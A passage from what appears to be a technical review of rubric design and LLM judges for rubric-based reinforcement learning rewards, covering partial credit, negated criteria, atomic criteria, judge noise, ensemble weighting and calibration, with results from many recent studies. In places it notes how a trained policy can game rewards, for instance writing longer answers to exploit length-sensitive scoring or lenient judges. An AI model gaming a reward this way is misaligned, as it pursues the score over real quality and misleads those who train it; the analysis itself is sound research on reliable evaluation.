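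Graded scales need a description for every score a rater may give. In one phase of the Korean study, 47 of 1,440 scores fell between the printed descriptions, and the rubric had no rule for interpreting them. Some of the criteria that Zyska and colleagues studied had similar gaps.

A rubric can handle partly correct answers by adding a middle level. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 101 research tasks with 2,593 human-written criteria. Nine annotators and three model judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) marked reports as satisfying, partially satisfying or not satisfying each criterion. Macro F1 between the judges and the annotators was 0.53 to 0.57 with three labels, and 0.72 to 0.76 when the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied".

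Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit introduces ambiguity, but much of the difference in scores between two-label and three-label grading may come from the number of labels. Someone guessing among equally common labels would score 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three, so a chance-corrected statistic would give a fairer comparison.

A judge may also be more lenient than human graders on a yes-or-no criterion for partial credit. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade chemistry exam answers against 27 criteria. It matched the human graders on only 5 of 32 answers (kappa −0.385) for a criterion about partially explaining an energy concept. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this to the judge giving credit for partial explanations that the graders had rejected.

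The names of the criteria suggest a more specific cause. The same question also has a criterion for the full explanation, and graders may have ticked only one of "full" and "partial". If so, they would mark "partial" as not met for an answer with the full explanation, while a judge that considers "partial" alone would mark it as met. Rewording "partial" as "Explains the first step but not the second" would remove its dependence on the other criterion.

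### Facts the judge cannot check

In *QUBRIC*, a method for writing training prompts and rubrics together, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish presupposing criteria, which rely on the judge already knowing the answer, from constitutive criteria, which contain everything needed for the verdict. "The response provides a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands when freezing" is presupposing because the judge has to know the explanation. The repaired version is "The response explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding", and the judge only has to check whether the answer includes that.

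Zhang and colleagues measured how well four judges agreed with Claude Sonnet 4 on criteria of each type.

| Judge | Kappa, constitutive (5,327 items) | Kappa, presupposing (59 items) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.61 |

All four judges agreed more with the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4, on the constitutive criteria, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. A kappa near 0.6 from 59 items has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2, which is larger than any gap in the table. The four comparisons also share the same 59 items and reference judge, so a few odd verdicts from Claude Sonnet 4 would lower all four figures. Answers also failed most of the presupposing criteria, and such an imbalance can lower kappa even if those criteria are no harder to apply.

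Zhang and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 as the reference because it matched human labels most often, on 86 of 100 verdicts. The other judges matched on 75 to 83. The annotators saw the judges' verdicts and reasoning before choosing their own labels, which may have inflated these figures.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), which pairs demanding instructions with expert-written rubrics, also advises putting the answer key into every factual criterion. The judge can then compare the response with the key instead of having to recall the fact.

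If an answer key contains a factual error, all the judges may agree on the wrong verdict. A key can also lead a judge to reject a correct answer that is worded differently, so Zhang and colleagues tell their judge to score concepts. For instance, an answer that should mention the "surface-area-to-volume ratio" can instead say that smaller objects have proportionally more surface.

### Negated conditions

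When a criterion forbids something, a judge that finds it in the answer should return "not met", but judges can notice the fault and still return the wrong verdict. In a preliminary check in *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), two judges wrongly passed an answer on a HealthBench criterion that forbids follow-up questions, although one of them had noted in its explanation that the answer asked some. An author can rewrite "The response does not ask follow-up questions" as "The response asks a follow-up question" and give it a negative weight. Sharma and colleagues phrase their negative criteria this way, so that "satisfied" always means the fault is present. The scoring code has to follow the same convention, or it will produce the sign error found in Gunjal and colleagues' examples.

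Reversing a criterion's wording doesn't help if the thing it forbids is unclear. Mehta and colleagues used the criterion "avoid alliteration", and their judge failed a poem for the phrase "his heart". They fixed the criterion by specifying poetic alliteration, the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds. "His" is normally unstressed, so the phrase no longer counts. The judge then correctly assessed both a poem that met the criterion and one edited to break it.

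A ban also gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one harmless phrase in a hundred. In a poem of 50 phrases, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, if the errors are independent. This is true whether the criterion reads "avoids alliteration" or "contains alliteration" with a penalty. A better definition lowers the error rate for each phrase, and a limit such as "no more than two instances" makes a single false alarm less likely to change the verdict.

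These are individual cases, so they show how a negated criterion can fail but not how often one does.

### Examples, context and longer wording

Adding examples is one of the few changes that researchers have tested against people's scores. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, used two existing collections of human ratings. One contains school essays on three writing tasks, with 13 separately scored criteria in total. The other has 50 instructions with five model answers each. Experts rated each answer overall and checked it against yes-or-no questions.

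The judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They scored either all the criteria in one call or each criterion in a separate call. A third version kept the separate calls and added three scored examples, one each of high, medium and low quality, along with background to the task where available. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order pairs of answers. It is 1 if they order every pair the same way and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

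| Change | GPT-4o, essays | Llama, essays | GPT-4o, instructions | Llama, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls instead of one | Better on 6 of 13 criteria, worse on 4 | Better on 11, worse on none | 0.167 → 0.464 | 0.166 → 0.445 |
| Context and examples added to separate calls | Better on all 13 | Better on 2, worse on 3 | 0.464 → 0.471 | 0.445 → 0.426 |

For the essays, the table counts only statistically significant differences. On the instructions, asking each question in a separate call made a large difference to both judges, which had leaned heavily towards "yes" when they answered all the questions at once. Huynh and colleagues suspect that an early impression of the answer influenced the later verdicts. Adding examples made only small changes to the instruction results, and these were not significant.

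GPT-4o gained from examples on every essay criterion, by 0.012 to 0.110. Llama did not, perhaps because it had less to gain. On the first writing task, Llama's tau with separate calls was already between 0.49 and 0.56, and examples raised GPT-4o to almost exactly that level. The kind of example probably mattered too, since each essay example answered the same writing task as the essay being assessed, whereas the instruction examples came from other instructions with other questions.

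Rubrics with fewer examples sometimes work better. Huynh and colleagues cut the examples in the original rubrics for overall essay scores from between 10 and 18 to three. Agreement between GPT-4o and people fell on two tasks, from 0.437 to 0.387 and from 0.695 to 0.687, but rose on the third, from 0.629 to 0.644. Only the examples for the first two tasks had included explanations of their scores. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the explanations may be more useful than the scores, though the rubrics also differed in other ways.

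Models newer than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 also respond unevenly to graded examples. Rao and Callison-Burch gave Gemini 3 Flash five graded answers before it marked the chemistry exams. Its accuracy on 819 verdicts rose from 78.0% to 80.7%, with 54 verdicts becoming correct and 32 becoming incorrect. They also removed three graded examples from the instructions for scoring 80 synthetic chatbot conversations. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-nano, but rose by 2.1 points for the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each version only once, so differences this small may be due to chance.

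An example can also be a few words inside the criterion. Sharma and colleagues added short lists in brackets, such as the name of a relevant policy or study. Macro F1 against human labels rose by 1.2 to 2.8 points with two labels and by 2.5 to 3.6 points with three. (Their text gives 3–4% for two labels, but their table shows the smaller figures used here.) They then had a language model expand the criteria with qualifiers and more examples, and macro F1 fell by 15 to 22 points.

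Sharma and colleagues suspect that the expansion changed what the criteria meant, so the size of that drop doesn't prove that longer wording confuses judges. If the annotators had graded against the original wording, a judge that applied the new wording perfectly would still disagree with them. Part of the gain from examples may also come from people and the judge reading the same text. The scores with examples match those in the paper's main results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the annotators probably saw the examples too.

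A language model can rewrite a rubric without doing such damage. Han and Kim told their model not to add new requirements, and agreement between people and five judges, most of them from 2026, changed by less than 0.01 on each of three datasets. An author who uses a model to polish a rubric should first check that the new wording still requires the same thing.

### Whether to split a criterion

Many rubric guides recommend atomic criteria, which test one thing each. *The Hitchhikers Guide* lists criteria that bundle several requirements as a fault because raters can't give consistent partial credit for them. If a criterion requires a dose and a warning, one rater may accept an answer that has only the dose while another rejects it. Splitting the criterion in two removes that choice and shows which part was missing. The physics instructors in Tang and colleagues' study faced a similar choice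 when they scored mathematical procedures.

Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI reply that splitting criteria literally makes the reward worse. They argue that it can push training towards confidently wrong answers that superficially resemble right ones. Their rule, "maximum viable atomicity", is to use the smallest meaningful unit.

The fever question shows what is at stake. Suppose 6 points are available for advice on medicine and urgent care, and the policy writes three answers. Answer P recommends 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram every six hours, which is a normal dose. Answer Q recommends 50 mg per kilogram every six hours, a dangerous overdose. Answer R gives no dose but tells the parent to get emergency help if the child struggles to breathe, which P and Q leave out. An author could write the criteria in three ways:

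- **One bundled criterion (6 points):** gives a safe dose of paracetamol and a sign that calls for urgent care.
- **Six literal criteria (1 point each):** names a medicine; states an amount per kilogram; the amount is 10–15 mg; states an interval; the interval is at least four hours; names a sign that calls for urgent care.
- **Two meaningful units (3 points each):** recommends 10–15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram at least four hours apart; names a sign that calls for urgent care.

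The table gives each answer's reward, with the GRPO signal in brackets.

| Version | P: safe dose | Q: overdose | R: urgent sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bundled criterion | 0 (none) | 0 (none) | 0 (none) |
| Six literal criteria | 0.83 (+0.98) | 0.67 (+0.39) | 0.17 (−1.37) |
| Two meaningful units | 0.50 (+0.71) | 0 (−1.41) | 0.50 (+0.71) |

The bundled criterion gives no training signal under a strict judge, and a lenient judge might award P or R all six points. The six literal criteria are easy to judge and every verdict is correct, but training on them makes the overdose more likely. The two larger units penalise the overdose and still credit P and R for what they got right.

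Badly chosen criteria are only part of the problem. Two of the six only check whether a number is present, and Zhang and colleagues, who also require atomic criteria, forbid criteria that follow logically from one another. Removing those two helps, but Q still gets 2/4 and R gets 1/4. The rubric still credits a correct interval, which has no value when the amount is dangerous. The rubric writer could add a large penalty for an overdose or keep the amount and interval in one criterion. Requirements that are useful separately, such as a dose and a warning sign, can go into separate criteria.

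The smallest unit also depends on what the user wants. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A criterion based on the literal request would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. Their rubric writers therefore read several model answers and restate what the user wants, and why, before writing any criteria.

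Neither side has strong experimental support in these studies. Mehta and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 900 tasks with such rubrics, and the share of criteria it met on unseen tasks rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. But they did only one training run and did not compare these rubrics with literally split or bundled versions of them. Han and Kim found that presenting a rubric as a list of smaller criteria slightly lowered agreement among five judges on news summaries, from an alpha of 0.577 to 0.556. But the judges gave one overall score, so the result has little bearing on rubrics with a separate verdict for each criterion.

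Huynh and colleagues did compare overall scores with scores on separate criteria and found no consistent winner. On the instructions, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.536 for overall scores and 0.464 for yes-or-no questions in separate calls. These figures are hard to compare, because Kendall's tau has a lower maximum when one rater uses only two values. If a fraction p of the human verdicts is "yes" and the judge's scores contain no ties, a judge that orders every answer correctly reaches only

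maximum tau = √(2p(1 − p))

The maximum for yes-or-no questions is 0.71 when half the verdicts are "yes" and 0.57 when 80% are. Overall scores on a five-point scale have a higher maximum, up to about 0.89 if people use all five points equally. The lower figure for the yes-or-no questions therefore doesn't show that splitting made the judge less reliable. The comparison between separate and joint calls is sounder because both used the same questions.

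### When the prompt is too open

Some prompts have so many good answers that no wording can fix the criterion. Zhang and colleagues give the example "Explain how can I do machine learning trading." A rubric could require a discussion of transaction costs, but a good introduction might reasonably leave it out. A rubric that only requires a good introduction would again rely on vague terms. To solve this, they rewrite the prompt and the rubric together before training.

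They first collect answers from four strong models and extract the key points. For the trading question, one key point is to avoid look-ahead bias, which occurs when future information leaks into a model's training data. A language model then writes a scenario with a problem that the chosen point solves. Here, a trader's model is 95% accurate on past data but loses money in live trading, and the trader processed all the data before splitting it into training and test sets. The new prompt asks for the most likely flaw and how to fix it.

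A language model writes the rubric by comparing a stronger model's answer with the policy's and turning the differences into criteria. The trading rubric requires the answer to identify look-ahead bias and explain how processing the data before the split caused it. Zhang and colleagues keep only prompts on which the untrained policy passes 20% to 50% of the time.

Narrowing a prompt without key points can make its criteria worse at separating answers. One user asked what testosterone level is safe for men. The simple rewrite asked for the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline, and all four sample answers failed all six criteria. The version based on key points described an athlete's test result and asked for an assessment, and 10 of its 13 criteria separated the four answers. In two other cases, using key points raised the number of criteria that separated the answers from 0 of 6 to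 5 of 7 and from 0 of 4 to 7 of 9. These are three selected cases with four answers each, and a criterion can also separate answers because the judge made a mistake.

Some direct evidence suggests that open prompts are harder to grade. Zhang and colleagues measured a prompt's openness by the variety of words in four sample answers. Judges disagreed on 12.1% of verdicts for the most closed quarter of prompts and 17.6% for the most open quarter. The rank correlation was only 0.104, so openness explains little of the variation in disagreement between prompts. The correlation also doesn't show that narrowing a prompt would reduce disagreement about its answers, so they call rewriting prompts only a plausible way to make grading more consistent.

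Their main result is that training with the full method raised the policy's score on the hard prompts of ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a judge compares pairs of answers, from 71.0 to 76.5. From the same starting score, training with rubrics for the original prompts lowered it to 68.6, and training with scenarios written without key points raised it to 73.6. The full method also changed how the rubrics were written and which prompts were kept, so the rewritten prompts don't account for the whole gain.

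Rewriting prompts works for training, where developers can choose the prompts freely, but not for grading answers to questions that real users have already asked. It can also make a criterion too specific. One rewritten prompt was about moving a team of software testers to automated tools, and its rubric required a combination of two products, Cypress and Selenium. All four sample answers met this criterion, and judges should find it easy to apply, but a sound plan that used another tool would fail.

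## How much of the noise comes from the judge

Two judges can reach opposite verdicts on a clear criterion. One training question in *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) asks whether anyone may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric requires a clear statement that nobody should. One answer concluded that overriding the refusal could be justified. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o-mini rated that answer 4.99 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rated it 1.96. Better wording would hardly have helped, because the criterion already states what the answer must say.

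### Three kinds of judge error

A judge may give different verdicts when it checks the same answer twice. Two judges may differ from each other on every run, because each applies certain criteria in its own way. And a judge may be steadily too lenient or too strict, sometimes in a way that all available judges share. A simple model of a score keeps these errors apart:

score = quality + shared error + this judge's own error + this run's error

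A developer can reduce some of the noise by averaging the scores of K judges, each run m times. If the errors are independent, the variance of the run error falls to 1/(K × m) of its original size, and the variance of the judges' own errors falls to 1/K. Averaging does not change the error that all the judges share.

In the fever example, the disputed sentence "see a doctor if things get worse" decided whether answer A earned 1.0 or 0.5. A judge that accepts the sentence on 60% of runs gives an average reward of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Averaging five runs cuts the standard deviation to 0.11. If the judge accepts the sentence every time, the reward is always 1.0, so further runs add nothing, and a second judge helps only if it rejects the sentence.

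GRPO cancels any leniency that raises every answer's score equally. But on a yes-or-no criterion, leniency can only raise the scores of failing answers. If a judge accepts a share *a* of failing answers and rejects a share *b* of passing ones, the gap between a passing and a failing answer shrinks on average from 1 to 1 − *a* − *b*, so a criterion of weight *w* has an effective weight of *w*(1 − *a* − *b*). With the error rates that Zhu measured on science checklists (*a* = 10.4%, *b* = 0.1%), a criterion keeps about 90% of its weight. Equal shrinkage on every criterion would mostly cancel when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but the errors Zhu found clustered on a few checklist lines. Uneven leniency shifts influence towards the criteria that the judge applies strictly.

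Judges may share some errors, such as favouring longer answers, and averaging their scores would not remove an error they all make. Liu and colleagues trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the same rubrics with different judges. Its answers averaged 1,610 characters before training and between 3,016 and 4,742 afterwards, for the four judges whose lengths they report. The rubrics may have contributed, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. But when the researchers added a length penalty to training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, answers shrank from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and the test score rose from 0.296 to 0.314.

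### Repeated runs and different judges

Recent judges rarely change their verdicts between runs. In *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark for coding agents, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 judge 30 answers to questions about codebases five times each. Its verdicts were unanimous on all but four of 510 items (99.2%). In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B assess ten solutions to maths problems ten times each. It agreed with itself on 98.3% of verdicts and on 99.7% of its decisions about which step a criterion applied to.

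| Comparison | Source | Items | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, five runs | Raghavendra and colleagues | 510 | not reported | 0.983 |
| Three judges, in pairs | Raghavendra and colleagues | 1,306 | not reported | 0.74–0.84 |
| Three judges, each against people | Raghavendra and colleagues | 200 | not reported | 0.78–0.88 |
| One judge, ten runs | Xie and colleagues | about 66 | 98.3% | about 0.96 (estimate) |
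| The same judge against people | Xie and colleagues | 664 | 89.3% | 0.76 |

Both repeat tests gave 0.983, but this is a kappa in one and raw agreement in the other. The estimated kappa of 0.96 for the second assumes chance agreement of about 55%, as in Xie and colleagues' comparison with people. The number of items in their repeat test is also an estimate, based on their average of 6.6 criteria per solution.

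The three coding judges (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.74 to 0.84. Opus 4.5, which Raghavendra and colleagues ran repeatedly, agreed with itself at 0.983, so its shortfall from perfect agreement was about a tenth of theirs or less. The comparison is rough because Opus 4.5 was not one of the three judges. In the maths study, one judge disagreed with itself on 1.7% of verdicts and with people on 10.7%. Running the same judge again would therefore remove little of the error in either setting.

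Several features of these studies probably raise all the figures. The criteria mostly concern facts that a judge can find in the text, such as whether a change to the code moves a helper into a shared package, or whether a solution reports the value 10. Three experts audited every SWE Atlas task, and the researchers removed criteria that at least two experts considered invalid, over-prescriptive or ambiguous. The judge's instructions also settle questions that criteria often leave open. If a criterion lists examples after "such as", one of them is enough, and if it contains several checks, the answer must pass all of them. Rao and Callison-Burch's criteria often asked for explanation or critical analysis, and their two judges reached a kappa of only 0.53.

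The comparison with human graders may make the chosen judge in particular look better than it is. Raghavendra and colleagues adopted Opus 4.5, which had the highest kappa with human graders (0.88, against 0.84 for GPT-5). With 200 verdicts, each figure has a margin of roughly ±0.07, so the ranking could be due to chance. Opus 4.5 also wrote some of the graded answers.

Repeat runs would also miss an error caused by a criterion worded the opposite way from how it is scored. In a worked example in the SWE Atlas instructions, a criterion begins "Does NOT introduce a new dependency on `unsafe` Rust code" (code that bypasses some of the language's safety checks), but the judge must answer YES if the change does introduce such code. A judge that followed the literal wording would be wrong every time, so its repeat runs would agree with each other.

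### The answer scale

A yes-or-no criterion forces each borderline answer to one side, so a single disagreement changes the reward by the criterion's full weight, which was half the reward for answer A. If the judge could also choose "partly met" for half the points, a disagreement between "met" and "partly met" would change the reward by only 0.25. The third label also adds a second boundary where judgments can differ, so exact agreement can fall even as the error in the reward falls. Sharma and colleagues found a lower macro F1 with three labels, but F1 counts a near miss as a complete miss, so this result doesn't show whether two or three labels are better for training.

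The range of a numerical scale also affects the scores. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 25 items from each of six benchmarks covering sentence similarity, toxic language, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and chatbot answers. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored all 150 items three times, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The researchers compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average.

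| Scale | Intraclass correlation, people and models | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.111 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.122 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.115 |

The 0–5 scale matched people's scores best overall and on four of the six benchmarks. But 0–100 was better for sentence similarity, and 0–10 was better for the chatbot answers, which most resemble the output that rubric rewards score. The pattern was weaker for individual models. The 0–5 scale was best for three models, tied with 0–100 for one and was worse than 0–100 for two.

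These results provide little evidence about how to score a single criterion. Li and colleagues asked for one score per item and had no met-or-not-met condition. They also allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater could give 3.7 out of 5 as easily as 7.4 out of 10. The experiment therefore compares ranges of numbers and doesn't establish how many levels a criterion should have. It also compares panel averages, whereas most training runs use one judge.

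That last difference is large for open-ended answers. On the chatbot items, scored from 0 to 5, the panel of six models had an intraclass correlation of 0.63 and the panel of twelve people had 0.90. Adjusting for panel size, I estimate that a single model would have about 0.22 and a single person about 0.43. One overall score from a model is a weak signal for such answers on any of these scales.

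### Freezing the rubric and asking for evidence

RULERS, a scoring method from Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, limits how much a judge can reinterpret a rubric from one text to the next. It has three steps:

1. **Freeze the rubric.** A language model converts the rubric into a fixed checklist. For school essays, this has 20 items on the claim, the evidence, the organisation and the language. Software locks the checklist, and every essay gets the same one.
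2. **Demand evidence.** The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). For an item about a particular claim or error, it must quote a numbered sentence word for word, and a program checks that the quotation is really there. For an item about organisation, it cites a paragraph. It can flag items that no short quotation could support.
3. **Calibrate.** A statistical model fitted to 200 texts with human scores converts the results to the human scale. This corrects a judge that is steadily harsher or more lenient than people.

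In a published example, a student's essay urges readers to join an overseas aid programme. The judge gave 2 for stating a position, quoting from the opening sentence, and 1 for explaining how the evidence supports that position. The four groups of items scored 4, 4, 3 and 3 on the essay scale. Calibration turned these into a final score of 4 out of 6, the same as the human score.

Hong and colleagues tested four judges on four collections of texts. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. RULERS beat all four alternative methods in 14 of the 16 combinations of judge and collection. With GPT-4o-mini on the largest essay collection, it reached 0.708, against 0.458 when the judge read the rubric and gave a score. Adding the calibration used in RULERS raised the simpler method to 0.541, so calibration can account for about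 a third of the gain.

It is harder to tell how much the other two steps contribute. Removing the lock lowered kappa on all four collections, by 0.02 to 0.07, and removing the evidence requirement lowered it by 0.02 to 0.05. The consistent direction is some evidence that both steps help, but each drop is less than one and a half standard errors if the errors are independent.

The quotation rule targets the kind of leniency that Zhu found, where a judge credits a point that the answer never makes. In the bone-marrow case, GPT-4o-mini would have had to quote a statement that nobody should override the child's refusal, and the answer contained no such statement. But the program only checks that the quoted words appear in the answer. "See a doctor if things get worse" does appear in answer A, so a lenient judge could still cite it as advice on urgent care.

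Hong and colleagues tested RULERS only on scoring, and it would need changes before it could supply a training reward. Thousands of essays can share one checklist and one set of human scores, while every question in Gunjal and colleagues' data has its own rubric, so collecting 200 human scores for each would be impractical. In the essay example, the calibration model also takes text length as an input. That may improve predictions for students' essays, but a policy could exploit it by writing more.

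### Weighting two judges and dropping disputed answers

The choice of judge affects the trained model. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, models trained with the same rubrics but five different judges scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 before training. In Xie and colleagues' maths training, replacing the judge with the much smaller Qwen3-4B lowered average accuracy only from 72.5% to 71.0%, but part of the reward came from checking the final answer.

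Liu and colleagues' remedy, RaRE (Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles), uses two judges. Each judge sees the whole rubric, without its weights, and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 5. Before a language model writes a digit, it assigns a probability to each possible digit. RaRE reads these probabilities, p(1) to p(5), and calculates an expected rating E, a variance V and a confidence c for each judge:

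E = Σ k × p(k)

V = Σ (k − E)² × p(k)

c = 1 ÷ (1 + V)

The reward is the average of the two expected ratings, weighted by confidence and divided by 5:

reward = (c₁E₁ + c₂E₂) ÷ (5 × (c₁ + c₂))

Suppose the first judge puts 90% on a rating of 4 and 10% on 5. Its expected rating is 4.1, with a variance of 0.09 and a confidence of 0.92. The second judge puts 20% on 2, 40% on 3 and 40% on 4, so its expected rating is 3.2, with a variance of 0.56 and a confidence of 0.64. The reward is 0.746, slightly above the plain average of 0.73, because the first judge has higher confidence and its higher rating therefore gets more weight.

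RaRE then measures the disagreement between the judges as a share of the scale:

D = |E₁ − E₂| ÷ 4

In the example, D is 0.9 ÷ 4 = 0.225. Liu and colleagues set the limit on D at 0.30 for medicine and 0.40 for science. If an answer's D exceeds the limit, RaRE replaces its reward with the average reward of the answers it keeps in the group. The GRPO signal for that answer is then zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

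Confidence weighting accounts only for uncertainty within a single judge's rating. GPT-4o-mini's 4.99 for the bone-marrow answer implies a confidence of at least 0.96, because a rating that close to 5 allows almost no variance. The weighting would therefore have given the wrong verdict almost full weight. Dropping catches this case, since D is 0.76, but it couldn't catch an error that both judges made.

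The table gives HealthBench scores in percent for the trained models. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers first, and GLM-5.3-Flash, which was not used in training, regraded some of them.

| Judges used in training | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7 | not reported |
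| Gemini and DeepSeek, average with dropping | 34.7 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weighting | 33.0 | not reported |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighting with dropping (RaRE) | 36.4 | 35.5 |

A plain average of two judges scored between them, and confidence weighting alone scored slightly below both judges in its pair. The full method came first under both graders. The Gemini and DeepSeek pair with dropping beat every single judge under GPT-4o-mini, but fell below DeepSeek alone under the independent grader. On GPQA-Diamond, the science test with an answer key, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, but Liu and colleagues report that RaRE's gains on this test are not statistically significant across five training runs.

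The HealthBench gain may also be partly due to chance. The published intervals reflect variation between test questions, and each score appears to come from a single training run. When Liu and colleagues varied the limit for the Gemini and DeepSeek pair, the score on 1,000 questions was 0.314 with no answers dropped, 0.273 with about 2% dropped, 0.330 with 5% and 0.301 with 9%. There is no obvious reason why dropping 2% of the answers would lower the score by four points when dropping 5% raises it by nearly two. Differences of several points between otherwise similar training runs would explain this, and RaRE's lead over the best single judge is only 2.5 points. In another test, GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward, and the second judge only identified disputed answers. Dropping those answers raised the score only from 33.9 to 34.2.

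Liu and colleagues examined 25,600 answers from four runs with GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek judge. RaRE had dropped 25.35% of them, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.61% of those cases, so most disputes came from one judge being consistently more lenient. Even a constant gap between judges can make RaRE drop answers, although GRPO cancels such a gap. If one judge rated every answer 1.3 points higher than the other, D would be 0.325 for every answer, and with a limit of 0.30 RaRE would drop the entire group even though the judges ranked its answers identically. Subtracting each judge's group average before comparing their ratings would avoid this.

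Dropping answers on which the judges disagree may also discard the most useful penalties. Liu and colleagues warn that one judge may correctly flag a safety problem that the other misses. If only the stricter judge notices a dangerous dose, the answer gets a signal of zero instead of a negative one, so training does not discourage it. Liu and colleagues tried reusing dropped answers later in training but saw no improvement. At the rate they measured, a run of 6,400 answers loses about 1,600. Reading a sample of those would show how often the stricter judge was right.

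## How criteria work together: coverage, overlap and weights

A criterion that every answer in a group meets, like the spelling criterion in the Korean writing rubric, can be perfectly reliable and still have no effect on GRPO training. The same is true of a criterion that every answer fails.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that between 52.3% and 80.5% of criteria got the same verdict for every answer in a group, depending on the dataset and the policy. In a weighted sum, these criteria add the same amount to every answer's score, so most of the verdicts a developer pays for cancel out when the answers are compared.

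A criterion that every answer meets can still do harm if the judge makes a rare mistake. Suppose all eight answers in a group meet it, and the judge wrongly fails one answer in a hundred. The chance of at least one false failure is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. If one answer fails and the other criteria don't separate the group, that answer gets a GRPO signal of −2.65 and the rest get +0.38. The criterion's weight doesn't change these signals, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, leave out this division. They point out that dividing gives rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 much the same signals as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. In a diagnostic comparison, the policy improved faster and reached a higher peak without the division.

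### Easy agreement and useful differences

Weng and colleagues had GPT-5 write the rubrics for their training prompts. Their instructions include three relevant requirements. Judgeability means that a judge can decide each criterion separately, as "yes", "part" or "no". Resolution means that the rubric distinguishes between answers that are all broadly acceptable. Anti-saturation means that most criteria should not quickly become "yes" for every answer.

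Judgeability can conflict with the other two. The easiest criteria to judge check whether something is plainly present, and a policy can quickly learn to include it. The instructions therefore warn against rubrics that only check whether an answer mentions A or B. They call for criteria such as whether a passage advances the task or whether the intermediate steps support the result. These resemble the critical-analysis criteria in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, on which two judges disagreed more often than on the rest.

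A criterion with more judge errors can still be the more useful one. Take two criteria for the fever question:

| | Names a medicine | Explains when home treatment is no longer enough |
|---|---|---|
| Better answers that really meet it | 98% | 80% |
| Worse answers that really meet it | 94% | 40% |
| Verdicts the judge gets wrong | 1% | 10% |
| "Met" verdicts, better answers | 97.0% | 74% |
| "Met" verdicts, worse answers | 93.1% | 42% |
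| Gap in the verdicts | 3.9 points | 32 points |

The judge makes ten times as many mistakes on the explanation criterion as on the medicine criterion, but its verdicts on the explanation separate better answers from worse ones by eight times as much. Selecting only the criteria with the highest agreement would keep the medicine criterion and drop the explanation criterion.

Selecting criteria by how much their verdicts vary within a group can favour noisy ones, because a judge that tosses a coin produces as much variation as possible. Two recent methods, POW3R and DIVA, adjust weights according to how much verdicts or scores vary across answers. Variation is necessary for a training signal, but it doesn't show whether the better answers are the ones that pass.

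Weng and colleagues did not test their requirements one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes. They compared their rubrics with a judge's overall mark out of ten on RewardBench v2, a test of ranking answers. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the judge, the rubrics alone scored 77.0, the overall mark alone 80.0 and the two together 84.7. The overall mark evidently reflected something the separate criteria missed, such as how the parts of an answer fit together. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy, adding the overall mark to the rubrics raised the average over three benchmarks only from 47.2 to 47.8. Weng and colleagues steadily reduced the mark's weight to zero during training, which may explain the smaller effect.

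### Why a hundred criteria can be worth two

Writing more criteria is another way to cover more of an answer's quality. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) worked out when this helps. Their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, comes from Meta and starts from a model of how to choose between two answers using a rubric.

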